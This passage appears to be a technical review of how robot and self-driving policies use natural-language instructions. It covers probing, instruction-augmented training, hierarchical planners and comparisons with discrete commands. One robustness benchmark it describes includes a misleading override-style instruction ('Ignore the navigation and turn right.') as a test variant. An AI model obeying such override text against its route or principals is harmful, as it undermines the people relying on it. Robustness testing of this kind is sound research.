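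The models' internal values do carry information about the wording. Grant and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal values, to identify the type of instruction, such as correct, empty or negated. It was right more than 99% of the time for every model. But these types are easy to tell apart, and a probe shows only that information is present. Stronger evidence comes from altering the internal values. In four of the five models, editing the backbone's values where the instruction normally enters made the robot pursue a particular goal without any instruction, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. The goal information can therefore direct the arm, even though ordinary wording often fails to.

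In another experiment, Grant and colleagues recorded the action expert's internal values during one task and inserted them while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. Over 1,968 attempts, π0.5's movements matched the recorded task in 99.6% of the moments when the two tasks' movements could be told apart. In 50 trials on a real arm, the researchers moved the object 10–15 cm after the recording, and the arm went to the old position every time.

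They interpret this as evidence that the action expert stores movements tied to fixed coordinates. But the inserted values came from a scene with the object at its old position, so those values may have contained that position. Without the insertion, the same policy went to the object's new location.

### Changing single words

Removing the whole sentence can't show which words matter. Wulff and Cangelosi altered individual words for π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, using 10,000 moments sampled from recorded demonstrations of LIBERO's long tasks. They made five kinds of change:

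- a synonym for a verb or noun
- a more general word, such as "fruit" for "apple"
- the opposite direction, such as "right" for "left"
- an object that appears in no LIBERO scene
- an empty instruction

The researchers then used activation patching to measure how the change affected the action expert. They ran the model on the altered instruction, then repeated the run with one layer's values copied from a run on the original instruction. A large change in the flow-matching loss means that the layer carries information from the altered words that affects the movement.

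Both models reacted little to synonyms, general words such as "fruit", and absent objects. They reacted strongly to empty instructions and most strongly to reversed directions. The weak reaction to "fruit" could mean that the backbone connects the word with apples, but the equally weak reaction to absent objects suggests that the action expert may simply make little use of the noun in these scenes. In GR00T, naming an object that wasn't there had almost the same effect as replacing a noun with a synonym.

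The experiment can't show which explanation is right. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration, even when the new instruction called for a different movement. If a sentence says "right" where the demonstration went left, the prediction will move away from the demonstration whether the model follows the instruction or is merely disrupted by it. They also ran no rollouts, so they didn't test whether the arm would pick up the correct object. Their results show that direction words influence the predicted movement, but not that the models interpret those words correctly.

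The findings are also firmer for GR00T than for π0.5. To cover every layer, the researchers relied mainly on a faster estimate of the patching effect, which they checked by direct patching in selected layers. The estimated and direct results had a correlation of 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods gave effects of opposite sign.

The choice of tasks is another reason for caution. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, π0.5 completed 56.6% of attempts on LIBERO's long tasks even with an empty instruction, so the goal is often clear from these scenes alone. The nouns in an instruction might matter more when there are several possible targets, such as an apple, a pear and a tin of soup on the same table.

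### Adding instructions that the robot never followed

If a policy can usually infer the task from the scene alone, one remedy is to train it on examples that pair the same scene with several instructions, each requiring a different movement. Having people record such examples for every scene would be expensive, so *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates them from existing recordings.

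The researchers started with recordings of wheeled robots, most of which had no sentences attached. A program divided each drive into simple pieces, such as "turn left" or "go forward", based on how the robot had moved. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then described what the robot had done. Where one piece ended and the next began, it also proposed something else the robot could have done. For a robot that had driven straight down a walkway, for example, it might propose "turn right at the orange table".

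Each proposal also needed a movement. Gemini matched the proposal to a simple command, here "turn right", and a small policy that followed only simple commands produced the next eight steps. This policy could learn to follow commands because its training commands came from the recorded movements and so always agreed with them. Glossop and colleagues attached the new steps to the recording as an alternative ending and trained a VLA on the original and alternative endings together. The final dataset had 16,000 drives and 86,000 alternative endings.

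They justify the method with a lower bound on how much the sentence c reveals about the action a, given the observation o. If k is the simple command that describes the action, then

I(a; c | o) ≥ H(k | o) − H(k | c, o)

The first term grows when the same scene appears with different simple commands, and the second shrinks when the sentence makes clear which command applies. If a scene appears equally often with "left", "right" and "forward", and each sentence fits exactly one of them, the bound is 1.58 bits, the same as for three equally common driving commands.

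The bound has a gap, however, because the word "right" in "turn right at the orange table" already determines the simple command, so a policy could fit the example without learning anything about tables. The bound also does not depend on whether the description of the scene is true. Eleven people checked 440 labels and judged about 60% of the descriptions of actual drives and 70% of the alternatives to be correct. Most errors concerned how the movement related to the surroundings.

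The method still worked well in practice. Glossop and colleagues tested 27 instructions in an office corridor, a kitchen and a park, with five trials each. Some instructions only named an object to reach, so the robot couldn't succeed just by following a direction word. The VLA trained with alternative endings did 27% better than one trained only on descriptions of the actual drives. Glossop and colleagues also report that success roughly doubled, so the 27% must mean percentage points, with success rising from about 27% to about 54%.

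They repeated the experiment with a robot arm, using six tasks and ten trials per task for each model. The two models performed about equally when there were no distracting objects on the table. With distractors, the standard model often wavered between possible targets, while the new model succeeded about twice as often. The added labels helped only when the scene had more than one possible target, which fits the idea that they taught the policy to use the sentence.

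The alternative endings include movements but no new camera images, since nobody drove those routes. The policy learns how to start turning towards the table, but not what the camera would show halfway there. This may explain why it does worse around moving obstacles. When a person walked in front of the robot, success on six corridor tasks fell from 63% to about 40%, often because the robot avoided the person and didn't return to its task. Glossop and colleagues mention this explanation and also suggest that the policy may react too slowly because it makes only four decisions a second.

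Pretraining also mattered. A smaller network trained on the same data without a vision-language backbone could follow simple instructions but struggled with complex ones. Varied sentences in the training data seem to help most when the network can already interpret them.

### Rewarding dependence on the sentence

Lian and colleagues kept the recordings as they were and changed the training objective. Their method, LangForce, compares a prediction that uses the sentence with one that uses only the image. In the notation used above, it rewards

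log π(a | o, c) − log p(a | o) = log p(c | a, o) − log p(c | o)

The left side measures how much more probable the expert's action becomes once the policy receives the sentence. The right side expresses the same quantity as how much easier the sentence is to guess after seeing the action.

If the image alone gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9 and the sentence raises it to 0.95, the difference in log probability is log₂(0.95/0.9), or 0.08 bits. If two tasks are equally likely in the scene and the sentence raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.95, the difference is 0.93 bits. The reward therefore comes mainly from scenes where the image leaves the task unclear and the instruction clarifies it.

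To get both predictions from one network, Lian and colleagues added 64 learned tokens that carry information from the backbone to the action expert. The backbone processes its input from left to right, so tokens placed before the instruction contain information only about the image, while tokens placed after it contain information about both. Training uses both orders, but the finished robot uses only the second. The method approximates the reward with the backbone's predictions of the words in the instruction. It keeps training from changing the baseline prediction from the image alone, because the model could otherwise raise its reward by getting worse at that prediction.

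On four tasks in SimplerEnv, a simulator for policies trained on real robot data, the average success rate rose from 55.2% to 66.5% over 480 trials. The two versions used the same underlying model, so the change in training probably caused the gain. But SimplerEnv measures task completion, which can also improve if a robot sees or grasps better. A larger gain on scenes with several possible tasks would be more direct evidence of instruction following.

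This approach also can't add choices that are missing from the recordings. If every kitchen scene comes with only one instruction, there is almost nothing to reward. CAST can help there because it changes the data, but it also adds many incorrect labels. The two methods could probably work together.

*APT* attributes policies' tendency to use only the image and ignore the instruction to the action expert, which usually starts with random parameters, while the backbone is already pretrained on images and text. The paper therefore proposes pretraining the action expert too.

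### Keeping a fine-tuned robot open to new instructions

A model that follows varied instructions can lose this ability when it is trained on one new task. *Breaking Lock-In* (Huang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) calls this "lock-in" and distinguishes two forms. A robot whose new task was "put bread on plate" may keep picking up bread when asked for an apple, and one whose new task involved only the right-hand cup may keep reaching right when asked for the left one.

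They fine-tuned π0.5 on 80 to 100 demonstrations per task and made two changes, together called DeLock. The first is a training penalty on changes to the image encoder, the part of the backbone that processes camera images. This should preserve the encoder's ability to tell an apple from bread while the rest of the model learns the new movement.

The second change applies when the robot acts. The policy predicts a direction for the new instruction, v_new, and another for the instruction it trained on, v_old. It then exaggerates the difference:

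v = v_old + w (v_new − v_old)

With w = 1, the formula gives the prediction for the new instruction. Suppose positive numbers mean "right", and the prediction is 1.0 for the trained instruction and 0.8 for the new one, which asks for the left cup. The robot would still go right. With w = 10, the result is 1.0 + 10 × (−0.2) = −1.0, and the robot goes left because the formula has amplified the small effect of the new wording.

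The table gives the number of successes in 20 trials with the new instruction. RETAIN is an existing method that blends the model's parameters from before and after fine-tuning.

| Trained on → asked for | RETAIN | Penalty only | Guidance only | Both (DeLock) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green mug → red or blue mug | 0 | 17 | 9 | 19 |
| Blue block on green → green on blue | 6 | 18 | 7 | 19 |
| Bread → apple or carrot | 3 | 15 | 2 | 17 |
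| Lower microwave → upper | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Left plate → right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Right cup → left | 2 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Door labelled banana → apple | 1 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

Only the combination of the penalty and guidance worked for all seven changes. The penalty alone was nearly enough for new objects and colours, which suggests that pretraining had supplied the necessary knowledge and ordinary fine-tuning had damaged it. The penalty alone did not help with new positions, and guidance alone failed on them too, presumably because the two predictions no longer differed in a useful way.

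A much larger set of demonstrations helped with some changes but not others. A version of π0.5 trained on DROID succeeded in 18 of 20 trials with the apple or carrot, but in only 11 with the left cup. Huang and colleagues describe it as switching at random between the two cups in those trials. The policy never opened the door labelled with an apple.

Grant and colleagues dispute this explanation, arguing that the problem must lie in the action expert, not the image encoder, because their probes could identify the type of instruction almost perfectly. But a probe that distinguishes an empty instruction from a normal one doesn't test whether the model can connect "apple" with the apple on the table. Huang and colleagues' results for new objects support their own explanation more directly, though their results for positions suggest that something later in the model also fails.

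DeLock needs both the trained and the new instruction in advance, and someone has to choose w. When there are only two cups, moving away from the right one is nearly the same as moving towards the left one, but with three cups the exaggerated difference might not identify the correct one. The method could also make a coarse request more specific than the speaker intended. If a robot trained on the right-hand cup is told to "put a cup in the box", exaggerating the difference between the two instructions may steer it away from the right-hand cup, although either cup would do.

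## Fixed commands and language compared

An agent can take instructions as symbols from a fixed list or as sentences. Few experiments compare the two directly, because most papers choose one and compare policies within it. In the closest thing to a direct comparison, researchers used a strategy game and gave the same orders to one network as unrelated symbols and to others as words.

### Orders in a strategy game

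Hu, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*, built a simplified real-time strategy game in which each side gathers resources, constructs buildings and trains seven types of unit, from peasants to dragons. Pairs of people played against a program. The instructor wrote orders but could not move anything. The executor controlled the units and had to carry out the orders, even if they seemed unlikely to win the game.

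The 5,392 games produced about 76,000 orders, each paired with the actions that followed it. An order such as "Send all but 1 peasant to mine" took about seven actions on average. The collection contains more than 50,000 different orders.

The researchers trained one model to imitate each role. The instructor model picked from the 500 most frequent orders, and the executor model chose an action for every unit. They compared four executors:

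- The first received no orders and imitated the human players' actions directly.
- The second had a separate learned vector for each order, much as a driving model might have for "left", and a single shared vector for all rare orders.
- The third added up the vectors of the words in an order, so it could not distinguish "attack the dragon with the archer" from "attack the archer with the dragon".
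- The fourth read the words in sequence.

The table shows each executor's loss in predicting human actions (lower is better) and its results against the first executor.

| Executor | Loss | Won | Lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No orders | 3.15 | 41.2% | 40.7% | 18.1% |
| Orders as symbols | 3.05 | 49.6% | 37.9% | 12.5% |
| Words without their order | 2.89 | 54.2% | 33.9% | 11.9% |
| Words in sequence | 2.88 | 57.9% | 30.5% | 11.7% |

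About half of the total gain in wins came from having instructions at all, and the other half came from reading their words. Taking word order into account hardly changed the loss, although it may have led to a few more wins.

In these games the instructor model could issue only 500 sentences, so the executors that read words never received an order from outside the list. Their advantage must have come from training. A word-reading network can learn something about every order that mentions dragons from an example of "build 3 dragons", while a network that receives each order as a symbol has to learn each one separately. Reading the words can therefore help even with a fixed list of commands, if the list is long. With only four driving commands, a network can learn little about one command from examples of another.

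The instructor model showed a similar pattern. When Hu and colleagues lengthened its list from 250 to 500 orders, the win rate rose from 55.4% to 57.9% when the instructor represented orders by their words, but fell from 49.7% to 43.1% when it treated them as symbols. The symbol version could learn only from orders on its list, while the word version also learned from the rest of the collection.

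Orders in this game also overlap. A scout told to keep exploring should continue after the next order, which may be for another unit. The executor therefore received the last five orders, and its win rate dropped from 57.9% to 52.9% when it received only the current one. The driving policies described earlier follow one discrete command at a time, which is better suited to controlling a single car than an army.

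The comparison with direct imitation slightly favours the agents that used orders, because they had a second model and extra training labels. Winning also measures obedience only indirectly. Hu and colleagues noticed that the executor sometimes acted without instructions, partly because some human players had done so and partly because the executor had not fully learned how actions depend on orders. The instructor model also made mistakes, such as ordering an attack with a unit it did not have.

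### From a sentence to one of four commands

An early driving system combined the two channels by translating sentences into discrete commands. In *Conditional Driving from Natural Language Instructions* (Roh, Paxton and colleagues, 2019), a high-level policy takes the sentence and the camera image as input and outputs left, right, straight or lane following. A branched low-level policy steers and sets the throttle until it detects that the manoeuvre is complete, and the high-level policy then outputs the next command. For example, "turn left at first and then right" becomes a left turn, some lane following and a right turn.

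The researchers trained the system in one CARLA town and tested it in another. They compared it with a single policy that computed steering directly from the sentence and image.

| Instruction | Two-level system | Single policy |
|---|---|---|
| One junction | 100% | 58% |
| Two junctions | 96% | 0% |
| Ordinal, such as "take the second left" | 94% | 0% |
| All | 97% | 20% |

Both received the simulator's own perfect outline of the road. With ordinary camera images, the two-level system's overall success fell to 61%.

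The comparison shows that intermediate commands can make learning much easier, but it does not show that a policy cannot learn to steer directly from sentences. The two-level system learned from labels that marked where each manoeuvre began and ended, while the single policy had to connect a sentence with hundreds of frames of driving without such labels. Both were also small networks without a pretrained vision-language backbone.

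A version whose high-level policy read only the sentence, without the image, succeeded in 99% of attempts, so translating a possible instruction into commands did not require seeing the road. The image helped with impossible instructions. Roh and colleagues had trained the system to stop if told to go straight where no road continued, and to go straight if told to make an impossible turn. The version without the image did this in 74% of attempts, compared with 97% for a version that also used the image.

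The translation step also limits what a passenger can ask for. To collect realistic sentences, the researchers had one person drive in a simulator while another read a map and gave directions. Of the 4,889 expressions they transcribed, 913, or about 19%, requested something outside the system's set of actions, such as reversing or slowing down. They removed these, along with expressions that mentioned objects or structures, such as "take a left at the first building", and then generated the training sentences from templates. The 97% success rate therefore applies only to sentences that the system's set of actions covers. If a passenger mentions a building, the translator has no symbol for it, so the low-level policy never receives that information.

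### Instructions that made predictions worse

doScenes is a collection of sentences for the real drives in nuScenes. Six annotators wrote what they would have told a taxi driver to produce the recorded motion. Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer (2026), in *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving*, gave these sentences to OpenEMMA, an open-source driving program that uses a general vision-language model. They added each sentence to the prompt and told the model to prioritise it unless it was unsafe, but they did not train the model on the instructions.

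They measured the average displacement error, the mean distance between the planned and recorded positions. Over all 849 scenes, it was 6,201 m without instructions and 79 m with them. These large figures come from a few scenes in which the model placed the car far outside the scene, often when it should have stayed still. Instructions made such failures less common or less extreme. After the researchers removed the worst 2.5% of scenes, the error was 2.879 m without instructions and 2.929 m with them.

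Mi3 Lab's *doScenes challenge*, a prediction contest on this dataset, defines the instruction conditioning gain as

gain = error without instructions − error with instructions

For the filtered scenes, the gain is 2.879 − 2.929 = −0.050 m, so the average instruction made the prediction slightly worse.

Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues attribute this result to phrasing. Instructions of up to four words raised the error from 3.00 to 3.32 m, while those of 9 to 12 words lowered it from 2.92 to 2.89 m. Instructions that mentioned nothing in the scene raised the error from 3.01 to 3.40 m, while those that mentioned a moving object, such as "Follow the yellow car", lowered it from 2.83 to 2.76 m. The increases in error came mainly from coarse instructions like "Go straight".

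The paper also reports that the best-phrased instruction for each scene reduced the error by 5.1%. The researchers identified the best instruction by comparing the results of several runs. Because the model's output varies somewhat from run to run, the best of several runs would usually beat a single run even if the wording made no difference.

Yang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *NudgeVAD*, offer another explanation, which is that a sentence may repeat what a discrete command already contains. They worked with VAD, which makes a separate plan for each of three commands. If the command is already "left", the sentence "turn left at the next intersection" adds little. To test this, they kept a VAD planner unchanged and trained a small additional network to correct its plans:

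final plan = VAD's plan for the command + correction based on the sentence

The correction also depends on VAD's internal representation of the scene. The correction starts at zero, so the added network has learned every departure from VAD's plan. The baseline was a VAD planner given extra training without sentences. In one condition the command came from the car's past motion and the lane map, and in the other it was random during both training and testing.

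| Command | Error without sentences | Error with sentences | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From past motion and map | 2.729 m | 2.726 m | 0.003 m |
| Random | 3.118 m | 2.806 m | 0.312 m |

The sentence helped only when the command was useless. A working command without a sentence gave a slightly lower error than a sentence with a random command (2.729 m versus 2.806 m), although the researchers trained different parts of the planner in each case. A command chosen from three symbols may contain most of the information in a sentence that is useful for predicting a car's path over six seconds.

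Short instructions noticeably increased OpenEMMA's error, probably because the model had never learned how such instructions relate to driving plans, rather than because they repeated information it already had. OpenEMMA estimates the car's intention from the images, and its published description mentions no discrete command that a sentence could repeat. Redundant information should also leave the error about the same.

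The contest's final results fit this view but do not prove it. *A DVDrive Approach for doScenes Instructed Driving Challenge* (Fu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports that instructions again hurt the untrained baseline on the hidden test set, raising its error from 7.11 m to 7.20 m. Systems trained on instructions did far better. The winning entry, by Fu and colleagues, had an error of 2.09 m, and NudgeVAD came second with 2.68 m. But these systems also use different planners trained on driving data, and the winning team published no version trained without instructions, so nobody can tell how much of its lead came from language.

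### The same route in different words

Displacement error depends on how closely a plan matches one recorded drive. Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026), in *ICR-Drive*, instead let two language-driven models drive through CARLA and changed only the wording. The route, weather, traffic and random seed stayed the same. They rewrote each instruction in four ways, with eight variants of each. For "Proceed ahead and make a left turn", examples were:

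- Paraphrased: "Just up ahead, take a left."
- Ambiguous: "Make a turn up ahead."
- Noisy: "turm left at the junciton."
- Misleading: "Ignore the navigation and turn right."

The table gives each model's driving score out of 100 with the original wording, then how much each type of rewriting changed it. The full set of routes is longer and more complex than the short one.

| Wording | LMDrive, short | BEVDriver, short | LMDrive, full | BEVDriver, full |
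|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4 | 70.2 | 35.6 | 48.9 |
| Paraphrased | −14.9 | −9.0 | +5.1 | −5.6 |
| Ambiguous | −15.2 | −9.8 | −7.1 | −17.7 |
| Noisy | −14.4 | −0.5 | +9.4 | −6.1 |
| Misleading | −33.6 | −32.5 | −4.4 | −14.3 |

On the short routes, LMDrive lost about as many points from a paraphrase as from an instruction that omitted the direction of the turn. On the full set, paraphrases and spelling mistakes raised its score. But when the language model GPT-4o, rather than a set of templates, produced the noisy versions, LMDrive lost 5.0 points on the same routes, so the gain can't mean that it understands misspelled instructions better. Changes of this size apparently depend on the particular words, and perhaps on chance, since the paper doesn't report how much scores vary between repeated runs.

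GPT-4o's versions also changed which type of rewriting lowered scores the most. On the short routes, LMDrive lost 33.8 points with GPT-4o's ambiguous instructions and 27.4 with its misleading ones. BEVDriver lost only 12.8 points with GPT-4o's misleading instructions, compared with 32.5 with the template versions. The evidence that both models are sensitive to wording is therefore stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the four types.

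Hamid and colleagues classify ambiguous instructions as preserving the driver's goal, but "Make a turn up ahead" doesn't give the direction. At a junction with exits to both sides, a car can follow the instruction by turning either way, while the test counts only the original route as correct. Even a perfect driver would lose points, so part of the loss comes from the missing information rather than from how the models handle it.

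The misleading instructions raise a different problem. A car that turns right when told to "turn right instead" has followed its latest instruction, as a passenger who had changed plans would want, but the test counts the turn as a failure because the original route is still the goal. A model that ignored all instructions would perform the same however they were worded, so a small drop in performance is good evidence of robustness only if the model also follows ordinary instructions.

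The separate parts of the driving score can also be misleading. With ambiguous instructions on the full routes, BEVDriver completed 32% of the distance instead of 60%, but its infraction score improved from 0.82 to 0.95. A car that leaves the route early has less opportunity to break traffic rules.

Hamid and colleagues did not test a model that takes discrete commands. Paraphrases and spelling mistakes can affect such a model only if a separate program translates sentences into commands for it. Roh and colleagues' translator learned from template sentences, so it might also misread paraphrases and misspellings.

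### Reacting to a sentence and following it

LMDrive's falling scores show that wording affects its driving, but not that it follows instructions. *Cartender* tested the same model by giving it two different feasible instructions for one scene. When the instruction matched the recording, LMDrive's plans were on average 0.20 m from the recorded path, but it fulfilled both instructions in only 3.2% of pairs. SimLingo, whose training data include alternative trajectories made in a simulator, fulfilled both in 50%. The two models were tested under different conditions, so these figures can't be used to rank them.

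Like the robots trained with CAST, the paper's own policy learned from real recordings with added alternatives, but here a fixed procedure, rather than a learned policy, constructed the new trajectories. The training data also included instructions that were impossible to follow in the scene. The policy fulfilled both requests in 57.0% of pairs, compared with 23.7% for a policy with the same backbone that only imitated matching examples. The two policies also differed in how they chose among candidate plans, so the added data may not explain the whole gain.

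The policy estimates a number g between 0 and 1 for how well the scene supports the request, and uses it to set the influence of the instruction:

v = v₀ + g (v_c − v₀)

Here v₀ is the prediction without an instruction, and v_c is the prediction with one. DeLock used a similar formula with a weight above 1 to strengthen an instruction's effect, whereas the gate g can only weaken it. With this gate, the policy executed 14.2% of infeasible instructions, down from 53.4%. A car with four commands could use a similar gate, which would only have to check whether those four were feasible.

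Language can also describe driving style, which most command lists leave out. *A Steerable Vision-Language-Action Framework for Autonomous Driving*, by Gao, Glossop and colleagues, presents SteerVLA, a system for requests such as "I am carrying a cup of coffee, go slowly". A general vision-language model turns the request into a description of the next manoeuvre, such as "turn left cautiously", and a smaller driving policy uses that description to plan speed and direction for the next three seconds. Researchers have built many such two-level designs since 2022.

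The available recordings had only brief descriptions, such as "the car turns left", so the researchers had GPT-4o add details about speed, sharpness and style based on the car's recorded motion. People then judged whether the policy's plans matched the instructions it was given, without knowing which version had produced each plan. Each score in the table is out of 20.

| Training | All instructions | Turns | Speed changes | Average error over 3 s |
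|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sentences | 11 | 2 | 4 | 1.97 m |
| Original descriptions | 16 | 7 | 9 | 1.77 m |
| Detailed descriptions | 18 | 15 | 16 | 1.75 m |

The policy without sentences matched the instruction in 11 of 20 ordinary cases, because the driver's action was often predictable from the scene. It matched only 2 of 20 turns. Adding detail to the descriptions increased the number of correct turns from 7 to 15 but reduced the displacement error by only 2 cm. The doScenes contest ranks models by this error, so it could miss large differences in how well they follow instructions. *NudgeVAD* also reports that a lower error did not always mean that a plan followed its instruction better.

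SteerVLA's samples are small, and these tests scored single plans. The system also drove in CARLA, where it turned slowly for the passenger with the coffee and sharply for one in a hurry, but the paper reports examples without success rates.

### The two channels side by side

None of these driving studies trained the same policy twice, once with symbols and once with sentences of the same meaning, and then tested both on alternative commands. Much of the comparison is therefore inferred from how the two channels work. In the table, "tested" means an experiment changed the commands, wording or training while keeping most other conditions the same. "Inferred" means the claim follows from the design or from less direct evidence.

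| | Discrete commands | Ordinary language |
|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | Limited to the list. About 19% of expressions in one driving game asked for something outside it (inferred). | Can specify objects, speed and manner. Detailed training descriptions raised correct speed changes from 9 to 16 out of 20 (tested). |
| Unseen requests | Need a new symbol and new training examples (inferred). | Possible if the policy already connects the words with actions (inferred), but the fine-tuned π0.5 carried out almost no new instructions in one robot experiment (tested). |
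| Checking obedience | Testers can request every feasible command in a scene (inferred). | Testers can try only a sample of sentences, and judging the results is harder (inferred). |
| Sensitivity to wording | None, unless a program translates sentences into commands (inferred). | Paraphrases cost LMDrive 15 to 17 points on short routes (tested). |
| Data needs | A program can often compute the labels (inferred). Intermediate commands raised success from 20% to 97% in one small system, which also had extra labels (tested). | Needs varied sentences, ideally with several for the same scene. Adding such alternatives roughly doubled a wheeled robot's success (tested). |
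| Vague commands | One symbol may cover several branches, so the policy averages them or picks one (inferred). | Ambiguous wording cost two driving models between 6 and 34 points, partly because the correct route was no longer in the text (tested). |

A car can use both channels. SteerVLA's planner receives a routing command such as "turn left" as well as the passenger's sentence about the coffee, so the sentence can adjust the speed while the route stays the same. This could keep spelling mistakes and odd phrasing from affecting the choice of exit. However, if the passenger says "turn right instead", the two channels conflict, and the designer has to decide which takes priority.

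## Breaking a vague request into specific steps

A request such as "I spilled my drink, can you help?" doesn't name an action, and a robot's training data is unlikely to include a demonstration with that label. Many systems handle such requests at two levels. A planner, usually a language or vision-language model, reads the request and issues a short command such as "pick up the sponge". A low-level policy, the controller, turns the command into movements, and then the planner issues the next command. The instructor and executor in Hu and colleagues' strategy game divided their work in the same way. A robot built this way can carry out requests that nobody demonstrated, as long as the planner can express them as commands the controller has learned to follow.

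### Scoring steps by usefulness and chance of success

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, described an early system of this kind, SayCan, for a wheeled robot with one arm in an office kitchen. A language model asked about a spill may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which doesn't help a robot that has none. SayCan therefore restricts the language model to a fixed list of skills and gives each one a score:

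score = p(ℓ | i) × p(success | s, ℓ)

Here i is the request, ℓ is the short description of a skill, and s is the current state. The first factor is the probability that the language model assigns to the description as the next step. The second is the estimated probability that the robot can complete the skill from state s. Multiplying them assumes that a failed skill makes no progress and that a successful one makes progress with probability p(ℓ | i).

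The numbers in this example are invented:

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the vacuum cleaner (none in the room) | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Find an apple | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The vacuum cleaner has the highest language model score and the apple has the highest success estimate, but the sponge ranks first when the two scores are multiplied. SayCan runs the sponge skill, adds its description to the text and scores every skill again, repeating this until "done" scores highest. For a spill, the real system's plan was to find a sponge, pick it up, bring it to the user and stop.

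The success estimates come from reinforcement learning. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward equals the probability of success. Ahn and colleagues found that behaviour cloning produced better movements, so the policy that moved the arm could differ from the one that supplied the estimate.

They tested SayCan on 101 requests in a replica of the kitchen. Three people judged each plan and each attempt, and two had to agree that it was successful.

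| Version | Correct plans | Completed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 84% | 74% |
| No success estimates | 67% | not reported |
| Language model writes freely, each step matched to the nearest skill | 74% | not reported |
| No planner, request matched to the nearest known command | not reported | 9% |
| No planner, request given directly to the controller | not reported | 0% |

The success estimates helped most with 11 requests that tested whether the system accounted for the current situation, for example when part of the task was already done. The full system planned 64% of these correctly, compared with 18% without the estimates. The language model received no images, so the estimates were its only source of information about what had changed.

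The 0% in the last row is weaker evidence for having two levels, because the controller had learned from short skill descriptions and failed even on requests for a single skill, such as "Let go of the coke can". A controller trained on more varied sentences might have carried out those requests. In the real kitchen, the full system planned 81% of requests correctly but completed 60%, so about as many failed in execution as in planning.

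### Training the planner on results

SayCan's language model never learned from the robot's attempts, but *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner trained to find out which commands worked with a particular controller. In a 3D simulation, the agent had to reach a golden apple behind a gate that opened only when an object of the right colour lay on a sensor.

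The training data came from pairs of people, in which one typed instructions and the other operated the character. The controller learned to imitate the second person's actions, with the first person's messages as labels, and the researchers then froze it. The planner, which issued a new sentence every eight time steps, learned to imitate the messages and also received a reward when the agent solved the task.

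A single-level agent given the same data learned the two easy tasks but not the two hard ones, which had distracting objects and required exploration. The two-level agent learned all four. One likely reason is that its planner made only one decision for every eight made by the single-level agent, which made it easier to tell which decisions had led to the reward.

The planner needed both imitation and reward training, and learned none of the tasks with only one of them. The people's messages were meant for a human partner, who presumably made fewer mistakes than the controller. In the hard tasks, the trained planner used "Drop it" more often, and Ahuja and colleagues suggest that this command corrected the controller's errors. Freezing the controller kept the commands readable, because the planner and controller could not develop a private code.

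### A new command every second

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that accepts corrections while the robot works. The planner takes in the user's words and the camera images and produces a command such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". It runs again after one second, or immediately if the user says something like "that's not trash". The controller that carries out the commands is π0, the predecessor of π0.5.

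To train the controller, the researchers recorded people steering the robots and divided the recordings into labelled skills, most of them one to three seconds long. The planner needed vague requests paired with these labels, but nobody had recorded any. The researchers therefore gave a vision-language model the images and the label and had it invent a request that could have led to that action. For "pick up KitKat", it might invent "Can you get me something sweet?" The planner then learned to predict the label from the request and images.

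The tests covered clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator who did not know which method was running judged whether each command fitted the request and the scene. Hi Robot's accuracy was on average more than 40% higher than when GPT-4o was the planner. When a human expert typed the commands instead, the same controller worked almost flawlessly, so most of the remaining errors came from planning.

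Two further comparisons tested the design:

- Without the invented requests, the planner's commands fitted the scene but ignored the user's restrictions, for example by adding pickles that the user had ruled out.
- A single-level policy trained with the invented requests often cleared the whole table when the user had asked for only "the yellowish things".

Shi and colleagues credit the second result to the planner, which rechecks the request at every step. The training data may also have contributed. People had cleared the whole table in every recording, so the request added little to what the scene already showed. A short command, by contrast, names the next object, which is rarely clear from the scene alone.

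The planner can also remove negation. If the user wants the trash cleared "but not dishes", the planner can name one piece of trash at a time, so the controller never has to process the word "not". This is useful because adding "do not" had no apparent effect on π0.5 in Grant and colleagues' experiments.

### One model at both levels

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, used a single model as both planner and controller. Given a request ℓ such as "put away the dishes" and an observation o, the model first writes a subtask ℓ̂, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the action chunk a:

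π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) × π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ)

The first factor on the right doesn't contain ℓ, so the request affects the movements only through the subtask, as in Roh and colleagues' driving system. If the user adds that one plate is cracked but the subtask is still "pick up the plate", the part that moves the arm doesn't receive the warning.

The split lets each level learn from different data. Examples of movements can come from other kinds of robot, while examples of subtasks can come from annotated recordings and from supervisors who talked a robot through a job step by step. Only 2.4% of the examples in the first training phase showed mobile robots doing household tasks. Yet the trained robot cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, performing tasks that lasted 10 to 15 minutes. Black and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of sources, including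 the subtask labels and the supervisors' instructions.

### Goals at several levels in games

Games are a cheaper source of long tasks. *AceAction-5M* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) labels about 5,000 hours of human play from 42 games at three levels: the whole task, its subgoals and the immediate actions. In one example, an agent is told to approach a building, scout the entrance, fight the enemy and then retreat to recover. It may fight well but keep chasing the enemy when it should retreat. The labels mark where each subgoal starts and ends, to teach the agent when to move on to the next.

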